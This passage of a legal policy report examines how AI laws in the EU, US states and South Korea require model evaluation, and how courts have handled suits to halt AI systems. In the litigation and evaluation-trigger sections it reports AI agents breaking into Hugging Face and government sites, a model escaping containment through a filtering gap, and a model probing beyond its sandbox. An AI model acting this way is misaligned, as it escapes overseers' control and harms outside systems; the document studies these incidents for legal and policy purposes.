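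A code of practice fills this gap for companies that sign it. Signatories must send a report on the model and its risks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code requires the same risk management before a significant update. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

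Neither the Act nor the code sets a pass mark for evaluations. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether the model meets them. Official technical standards could eventually give more detail on what a proper evaluation involves, but the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

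The EU has come closer to setting a pass mark for one kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has barred companies from marketing an AI system that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company can hardly know whether its product is legal without trying to produce such images, although the rule does not require a test.

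### What the AI Office can do about a model

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, including the results of the provider's evaluations, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Act does not require the provider to publish those results.

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, by a deadline it sets. A provider that refuses risks a fine. METR, by contrast, could test Claude Opus 5.5 only on terms Anthropic had agreed to. A power like the AI Office's would have helped in the Bridges case, where the supplier of the facial recognition software kept its training data secret.

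To stop a release, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. So if a company had skipped its evaluation, the Commission could fine it or run its own tests, but could not use Article 93 to make the company do the evaluation. It could perhaps restrict the model instead, but the company would reply that a restriction is not "necessary" when nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. American judges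 similarly refused, in the alfalfa case, to presume that a missing assessment justified an injunction.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office wider powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The office alone now oversees most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. It can order the company to comply by a set date, impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, and take a system off the market.

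For a few high-risk systems that need an outside certificate, the AI Office will be responsible for testing before they go on sale, and it will use certified testing bodies to do this. The tests determine whether the system "may be placed on the market", so companies need permission to sell it. But this requirement will apply mainly to biometric products, such as face recognition, and a general chatbot would not need the certificate.

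### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a DPIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*. The organisation that uses a high-risk system must complete the assessment "prior to deploying" the system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems. A city that wanted software to rank housing benefit applications would have to describe how it would use the software, which groups the software might harm, how staff would supervise it, and what the city would do if something went wrong.

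The city must then notify the national regulator of the results but does not have to wait for approval. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database. The assessment is a written analysis of one use of a system and does not require anyone to test the underlying model.

This duty does not take effect until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were late. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out.

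Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every later copy of the same product. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2029 could apparently skip the assessment if the supplier sold the first copy in 2027 and has not redesigned it. In the Huduma card case, the judge had to decide whether an assessment duty applied to an older system. European lawmakers settled that question in the text and mostly exempted older systems, which gave suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline.

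*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, so national authorities could require closer scrutiny before deployment.

### Whether a private group can enforce the AI Act

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a regulator. The complainant needs no personal stake, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so Katiba Institute's opponents could not have challenged its standing to complain under the Act. But the provision quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* only requires the regulator to take the complaint into account. The GDPR goes further by letting people sue the organisation that misused their data and challenge a regulator that ignores them. The AI Act's specific right to complain about general-purpose models belongs to companies that build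 products on them.

Consumer organisations can also enforce the AI Act. Article 110 added the Act to the list of laws they can enforce under a 2020 directive on representative actions, and the Digital Omnibus made Article 110 apply from 27 July 2026. An organisation designated by a member state can ask a national court to stop a company's breach if the breach harms, or may harm, consumers as a group. The organisation does not have to prove that anyone has lost money.

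This may be the nearest European equivalent of Katiba Institute's claim, but it would be hard to win. The organisation would have to show a breach of Article 55, which sets no express deadline and no standard for passing. It would also have to explain why a risk such as a cyberattack on a power grid harms people as consumers. The developer would argue that a national judge cannot intervene, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. A court might reject that argument, since the directive exists to let consumer groups act alongside regulators.

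### The American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

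Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's use of outside assessors and the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

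SB 53 also requires the developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but SB 53 gives campaign groups no right to sue. California's general law on unfair business practices lets private parties sue over breaches of other statutes, but only if they have lost money or property. SB 53 does not itself give anyone the power to halt a release.

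New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General enforces it, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

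Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would have required organisations using AI for these decisions to assess the system's impact at least once a year. Only the Attorney General could have enforced this requirement. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026. Before the Act took effect, the legislature appears to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027 and requires no impact assessment.

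### Federal proposals and the rules for agencies

No federal statute requires a company to test an AI model before releasing it, and the testing framework in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. Federal agencies have stricter instructions for their own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" systems before use and to write impact assessments. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although their own officials could grant waivers. These instructions resemble the Kenyan rule in substance, but they are in an internal memorandum that outsiders would struggle to enforce in court.

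In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would follow a fixed schedule rather than precede each release, so a model launched the week after one audit could be in use for almost six months before the next.

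Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was pending in July and could have become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Neither proposal seems to have become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could adopt a federal standard. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

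### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no deadline tied to release and no pass mark. For "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring, companies only have to make an effort to assess the effect on people's rights in advance.

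The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The order matters more than the fine because the amount is trivial for a frontier developer.

| Law | Must testing come before deployment? | Must results be public? | Pass mark? | Who enforces? | Can a private group sue? | Can release be stopped? |
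|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation is compulsory, but only the recital and the code give a time | No | No | European Commission | Perhaps, if it is a designated consumer body | Yes, by the Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Yes, but a written assessment is enough | Summary only, for public bodies | No | Mostly national regulators | Perhaps, if it is a designated consumer body | Yes, by a regulator |
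| California, SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Yes, in summary | No | Attorney General | No | No express power |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Yes, in summary | No | Attorney General | No | No express power |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (never took effect) | Yearly assessment, with no test before first use | No | No | Attorney General | No | Possibly, by injunction |
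| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk assessment is compulsory, but has no set time | No | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | No express right | Possibly, by ministry order |
| US federal law | No, for private companies | No | No | Nobody | No | No |

### Publishing a framework and testing before release

If a developer's framework promises two weeks of outside testing for hacking ability before each release, and the developer launches a model after only three days of testing, it violates SB 53 by not following its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a fine, but the model stays on sale. The shorter test would have been legal if the developer had removed the promise before the launch, because SB 53 requires it only to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Since the law makes voluntary promises binding, cautious developers have a reason to promise less.

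In the EU, removing the promise would not help, because the Act itself requires evaluation. The regulator would have to decide whether three days of testing met the "state of the art", a technical question on which experts could easily disagree.

A rule that requires an assessment "prior to the processing", as section 31 of Kenya's Act does, is easier to apply, at least when the assessment is missing. The judge compares the date of the report with the date processing began. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to publish its report by the day of release, and anyone can check whether it did. But a report published on time can still describe very little testing.

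The American Enterprise Institute defends transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, since a regulator would learn almost nothing about a 2026 model from a 2024 hacking test. It is a weaker reason not to require developers to finish their evaluation before release, because that rule would not go out of date even if the tests changed every month.

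A deadline for evaluating an AI model is hard to set because a developer may use the model internally long before releasing it. Processing personal data, by contrast, starts at an identifiable point, such as when the first fingerprint is taken. SB 53 counts only access by outsiders as deployment, and for internal use it requires developers to send regular summaries of the risks to the state's emergency services office. The EU's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model escaped its developer's control during internal use, a test due before release would come too late.

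### The free-speech objection in the United States

An American law requiring an assessment before release could face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court has already blocked the DPIA requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The Act covered online services that children were likely to use. Before launching a new service, a company had to write a DPIA identifying risks to children, such as seeing harmful content. It also had to plan how to reduce those risks before children used the service, and give the report to the Attorney General on request.

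NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta. In August 2024, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a preliminary injunction against the DPIA requirement in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The judges thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship.

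The judges reasoned that the law forced companies to give an opinion on how lawful content might harm children, and that requiring them to reduce the risk pressured them to remove that content. In their view, the state was therefore using the companies as censors. The court did not accept that the reports were ordinary commercial speech, which gets less protection, and applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. California failed this test because it could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children about them, or enforced existing criminal laws. The confidentiality of the reports did not help the state's case.

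Courts have since blocked some reporting requirements but not others. Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In March 2025 a district judge blocked the whole children's design code again. The Ninth Circuit appears to have lifted much of that injunction a year later, but the DPIA requirement stayed blocked. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily stopped California from requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but let a separate emissions reporting requirement go ahead. The court gave no reasons, but it may have treated the two differently because measuring emissions calls for less opinion than predicting risk.

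In the ruling most directly about AI, however, a federal judge in March 2026 denied xAI's request to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that it regulates conduct. A carmaker must crash-test its cars before selling them, a drug company must run trials, and both must record the results. Courts do not usually treat such rules as censorship, because the writing is incidental to the test. The NetChoice judges left room for this argument, saying that a requirement to measure and report certain risks of a service might be acceptable. They objected to California's requirement because the risk in question was that children would see disfavoured speech. On that reasoning, requiring a DPIA about iris scans or stolen fingerprints should be acceptable.

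AI evaluations are harder to classify, since a language model's output is mostly text. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures an action, even if the model does it by writing code. A test of whether it spreads political misinformation is much closer to the requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Testing for help with biological weapons falls between these, because the danger comes from information, but that information is about how to kill people. SB 53 handles this fairly carefully by defining catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, and by excluding information that is already publicly available in a similar form.

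A law requiring developers to disclose their conclusions about risk is more open to a First Amendment challenge than one requiring them to disclose measurements. American courts give states more room to require facts about a product, such as that a model completed 30 of 50 hacking tasks, than opinions, such as Anthropic's rating of a risk as "low rather than very low". A legislature could therefore require developers to run the tests and hand over the results, and leave the judgement about risk to a regulator.

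## What happened when courts were asked to stop AI systems

AI laws give campaign groups no clear way to sue over a missing evaluation, so people seeking to stop an AI system in court have relied on older laws. In Europe they have mostly used data protection law, and two leading cases ended within weeks. In the United States they have used consumer protection and public nuisance law. The American suits aimed at model development all date from 2026, and by mid-November no judge appeared to have ruled on a request for a halt.

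### The Irish case over Grok's training data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises the social media platform X for the EU because X has its European base in Dublin. In 2024 X was using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 August the regulator applied urgently to Ireland's High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Data Protection Commission (2024) describes this as its first use of the section as lead regulator for the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024) explains that the section applies where the regulator sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The court can then suspend or forbid the processing.

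X agreed the same day to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September, 27 days after the application, X made that agreement permanent and the court struck out the case, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

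A promise of this kind, called an undertaking, binds a company much as an injunction does, because breaking it is contempt of court. An undertaking is also quick, since the judge does not have to decide whether anyone broke the law. But other developers did not learn whether they could train on public posts, or what a company should assess before it starts.

The undertaking was also narrow. It covered about twelve weeks of posts, and people could keep using Grok. xAI released a new version, Grok-2, five days after X first agreed to stop. Because the undertaking applied only to the posts, it did not settle what should happen to a model already trained on them. The Worldcoin judgment also left that question open.

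### The Cologne court's refusal to stop Meta

In April 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would start training AI on European adults' public posts on 27 May. It had paused a similar plan in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May.

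The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's own interests do not outweigh. The Cologne judges accepted that training an AI model was such an interest, and that Meta could not achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means. They found that users' interests did not outweigh it because the posts were already public, Meta removed direct identifiers such as names, and users could object or make their posts private. They also rejected a claim under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining a user's data across services without consent. In their view, putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not combine the data of any particular person.

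The right to object is the weakest part of this, because a woman whose friend posts a photograph of her cannot change the friend's settings and may not know the photograph exists. The judges also relied largely on Meta's own account of how much data it needed, as judges in urgent proceedings often must.

Meta's position differed from X's mainly because of what each company had done beforehand. X had been processing posts for about two months before it gave users a setting to opt out. Meta had held off for eleven months at the Irish regulator's request, and in May 2025 the regulator said Meta had since improved its notices, objection form and risk assessments. The Cologne judges noted that their view matched the regulator's. Meta's pause was the closest thing in either case to a halt that lasted until a company improved its assessment, and the regulator obtained it without a court.

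### Orders against a name and a function

A court can also restrict one part of an AI product. In February 2026 Eumi Lee, a federal judge in California, barred OpenAI from using the word "cameo" for a feature of its video generator Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). The claimant, Cameo, sells personalised videos from celebrities. The order lasts until the trademark case ends and covers only the name, so OpenAI could keep the feature under another name. Cameo got the order before trial because it had an established right and could point to the exact conduct that infringed it.

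A lawsuit over sexual images has moved more slowly. Four people are suing xAI in a federal court in San José, alleging that Grok generated sexualised images of them without their consent. KQED reported that the company asked Judge Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The plaintiffs were also fighting to keep their names out of the case. Although the alleged harm had already happened to identifiable people, the parties were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

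### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, mainly over how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT. He alleged negligence, deceptive marketing and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as safety or clean air. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state asked the court to order OpenAI to obey Florida's consumer protection law and stop collecting children's data without notice.

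On 28 September Uthmeier went much further and asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). It would also keep minors off ChatGPT and limit the chatbot's human-like manner (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). This is closer to the Kenyan orders than a plain ban would be, because OpenAI could continue development once a third party had approved its safeguards.

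Much of Florida's evidence came from OpenAI's own admissions. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists other incidents the state cited, including attempts on US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Florida called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", but accepted that none of the company's agents had yet shut down a power grid.

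The state argued that OpenAI had in effect consented, since its leaders had publicly called for enforced slowdowns. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a fair reply, because a company can sincerely support a limit on the whole industry while opposing one that applies only to itself.

OpenAI can also argue that the motion seeks more than the claimant could win at trial. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect what the claimant may win, and the June lawsuit was mostly about marketing, negligence and children. Only the nuisance claim has an obvious link to the training of future models.

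On 18 November, 51 days after Uthmeier filed the motion, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed it as under deliberation. OpenAI had voluntarily paused some training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so it began eight days before the motion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, instead dates the pause to after "Florida's filing", which makes it look like a response to the motion.

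### The suits by other states

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October in their own states' courts. They chiefly accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe when it could encourage self-harm, feed delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Jamaica's Charter put it on the state, but there is no accepted test for such alignment.

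*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and that, with Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. If one judge ordered OpenAI to stop developing a model and the other eight refused, OpenAI would still have to stop, because it cannot halt a model's training in only one state.

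California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

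This allegation complicates the case for courts ordering more testing. According to Bonta, the harm came from work on models with their safeguards removed, a kind of work that government testers also often do. An order to evaluate a model before release would not have prevented the attack, and might have required the company to run similar experiments.

### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

The broadest request came on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The claimants are the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Press accounts of the suit mention no test or assessment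 that would let the companies start again.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and then lists other incidents, including one in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But its main argument rests on predictions by the companies' leaders. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's November filing with the US securities regulator, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

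The claimants are using a California law that bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant sue over a breach of another law, even one that gives private parties no right to sue. In 1998, for example, California's Supreme Court let a group sue a grocery chain for allegedly selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal law on such sales did not provide for private lawsuits. A court can issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in a banned practice, so a claimant can sue before the practice begins.

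Lawyers had sued OpenAI under this statute before. In June 2023, sixteen people identified only by their initials included a claim under it in a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) about personal data used for training. They asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products, but withdrew the case that September without a ruling.

### Standing and the missing duty

The cigarette case would probably fail today. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private claims under this law to people who have lost money or property because of the practice. The four nonprofits must meet that test. The state's Supreme Court helped organisations like them in 2023, when it let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna. The court counted the 200 to 250 hours that the association's staff had spent helping doctors respond to an Aetna policy as a loss,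 but said that hours spent preparing a lawsuit would not count.

A group that advises schools about chatbots could perhaps show similar staff hours, but those hours must be a response to the practice the group wants to stop. Time spent answering parents' questions about ChatGPT is not a loss caused by the development of superintelligence. This requirement is much stricter than the "sufficient interest" test that Katiba Institute passed in Kenya.

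The nonprofits also have to identify an unlawful practice, and Bot Mutiny lists the five they name. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, though no statute forbids building a superintelligent system. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. Hacking is a crime when a person does it, but the main computer crime laws require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and the companies will reply that the agents acted against their wishes.

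To fill this gap, the nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, which California law prohibits. Their case therefore depends on the broad standard of reasonableness, whereas the court in Katiba could compare the date of a rollout with the date of an assessment. A claim based on SB 53 would be narrower and much easier to prove. If a developer had skipped a test promised in its published framework, the breach would be documented. The companies would object that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, and a court would have to decide whether that rules out a private injunction as well as a private claim for penalties.

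The companies may also say that California has already chosen how to regulate frontier AI and that a judge should not add a ban. California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1999 and held that a business is safe from this law only if another law clearly permits what it did or bars the claim, so the legislature's silence is not enough. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about risk, which is not the same as permitting them to take any risk they disclose. Still, California judges can decline such a claim if deciding it would require them to settle complicated economic policy, and freezing the whole industry's next models would come close to that.

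### Causation and preemption

An order stopping the five companies would not bind other developers, including the Chinese laboratories. The companies can therefore argue that it would harm them greatly while removing only part of the danger. Under nuisance law, however, a factory cannot keep polluting a river because other factories upstream pollute it too. The companies' argument has more force when a judge weighs the harms and benefits of an injunction, particularly if rivals would use the pause to catch up.

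Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is at present a weaker defence because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that could conflict with the states' claims. OpenAI lost a related argument in September, when a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court, holding that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption applies when federal law governs a field so thoroughly that a state claim there counts as a federal one. The ruling concerned only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence. That defence could become much stronger if Congress overrode state laws on AI development, as the draft bill published in June proposed.

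Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' claims, and the other defendants did not immediately respond to Reuters. None had filed an answer in court by 13 November, and there was no reported ruling. Some of the same companies also face a lawsuit in which the claimants allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. A court order to stop would help them somewhat in that case, since a company that stops because a judge told it to has not conspired with its competitors.

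### Regulators and campaigners as claimants

| Claimant and defendant | Legal basis | Order sought | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish data regulator v X | Data protection | Stop using posts to train Grok | Permanent undertaking | 27 days |
| German consumer association v Meta | Data protection and Digital Markets Act | Stop training on public posts | Refused | Less than six weeks after Meta's announcement |
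| Cameo v OpenAI | Trademark | Stop using a name | Granted until the case ends | Order in February 2026 |
| Florida v OpenAI | Consumer protection and nuisance | No new models without approved guardrails | Undecided in mid-November | 51 days by 18 November |
| Eight states v OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection | Changes to ChatGPT and, in some suits, limits on self-improving models | No reported ruling | Filed 14 October 2026 |
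| Four nonprofits v five developers | Unfair competition law | Stop developing or deploying new models | No reported ruling | Filed 12 November 2026 |
| California v OpenAI | Unfair competition law and nuisance | End the nuisance, an injunction and penalties | No reported ruling | Filed November 2026 |

Two cases on different facts cannot establish that regulators do better than campaigners, although the Irish regulator got what it wanted in a month and the German campaigners lost. The advantage is clearer under the American rules. Bonta is using the same unfair competition law as the nonprofits but, unlike them, does not have to show that he lost money. He can also sue directly over a public nuisance, while a private claimant would have to show a special injury.

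Who pays for a mistaken order also differs. An American claimant who wins an injunction before trial must normally put up security, money that compensates the defendant if the order was wrong. California exempts the state, and a Florida judge can excuse the state government. If a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million, a nonprofit could hardly offer security for one company, let alone five. A judge can set a lower sum, but the companies would certainly ask for a high one.

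Regulators also have investigative powers, which matter because the important evidence is inside the companies. But a regulator may settle for less than the public needs, as the Irish one arguably did, or may choose its target for political reasons. Nine of the ten state suits described here name only OpenAI, and the tenth, Florida's, adds only OpenAI's chief executive, although Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems. The nonprofits' case has the merit of treating the leading developers alike.

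### Stopping training and stopping release

Halting a model's training usually hurts fewer people than halting a system already in use. Nobody relies on a model that does not exist yet, so a judge would not have to weigh harm to anything like the million Kenyans who were waiting for ID cards. If a court took away a chatbot that people use at work, users would feel the loss immediately, and the developer could call witnesses to describe it.

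Training is harder to police than release, however. Anyone can see whether a company has released a new model, but to find out whether it is training one, a court would need access to its data centres or records, and would have to distinguish a new model from an update to an old one. The Irish undertaking avoided some of these difficulties because it named a category of posts and two dates, but outsiders still could not easily check whether X complied.

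Enforcement is easier in the American cases because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where the nonprofits and Bonta sued. The court can enforce an order against the people who decide what to train, which Kenya's High Court could not do with Worldcoin's foreign owners.

### Predicted harm in the AI cases

Judges have been willing to consider AI cases before any harm occurs. The Cologne court ruled on a consumer association's challenge to training that had not started. The association lost because the judges found no likely breach of the law. In Ireland, the regulator relied on a risk to people's rights, and X backed down before a judge had to decide how serious the risk was. Both claimants could rely on a statute that governed the exact activity they wanted to stop.

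Without such a statute, the nonprofits have to rely more on the prediction. Amodei's 25 percent is a striking number for an executive to give, and they can use it as a statement by one of the defendants. But it was a guess about the future of AI as a whole. It doesn't show how much one company's next model adds to the danger, which a judge would need to know.

Suppose a single AI model added a 0.25 percent chance of killing everyone alive. With eight billion people in the world, the expected loss would be 20 million lives, which would outweigh any commercial interest. But a federal judge applying the *Winter* test, from the Navy sonar case, would ask whether the harm was likely, and a 1 in 400 chance does not meet that standard. California's courts are more flexible, because a strong showing of harm can partly make up for a weaker legal claim, and vice versa. They still require some real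 prospect of winning, however, and no judge can reliably estimate the risk.

The companies' break-ins give a court a stronger basis for an order. Bonta can start from an attack that OpenAI admits its agents carried out, so he does not need to prove that AI might destroy humanity. If he wins, an order tailored to that harm would probably cover how OpenAI contains and monitors its models during testing. OpenAI says it has already stopped connecting frontier training to the live internet, so it might accept much of the order and keep building new models.

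## What a court order to evaluate an AI model would have to specify

Kenya's High Court could order an assessment of the Huduma card in one sentence because section 31 of the Data Protection Act already specified what the assessment must contain and when it was due. A judge who told an AI developer only to "evaluate the model" would leave almost everything undecided, including when to test and how thoroughly.

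Suppose a country requires frontier developers to evaluate their models for severe risks and lets campaign groups sue over a breach, which no AI law clearly does today. An imaginary developer, Larch, skips the evaluation, and a group sues and wins. The judge then has to write an order that Larch's engineers can follow and outsiders can check.

### The event that triggers an evaluation

Release is the easiest trigger for a testing requirement to enforce because it is public. But several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers were still training or testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that in September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. A duty to test before release would not yet have applied to that model.

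The judge could instead require an assessment before training starts or continues. Larch would have no finished model to test, so it would have to explain in writing how it planned to contain, monitor and shut down the model. An AI assessment looks most like a DPIA at this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

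Internal use should be a separate trigger for evaluation, because employees may give a model access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI reported that during a limited internal rollout, a model built for long tasks often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models had stopped. It also looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company halted access, wrote new tests based on what had happened and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before letting staff use the model again on a restricted basis. A judge might have ordered much the same steps, but only after the first employees had used the model.

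The order would have to define when internal use begins and require Larch to report the date, because outsiders cannot see when that happens. One workable definition is the first day any employee gives the model a task and tools to carry it out.

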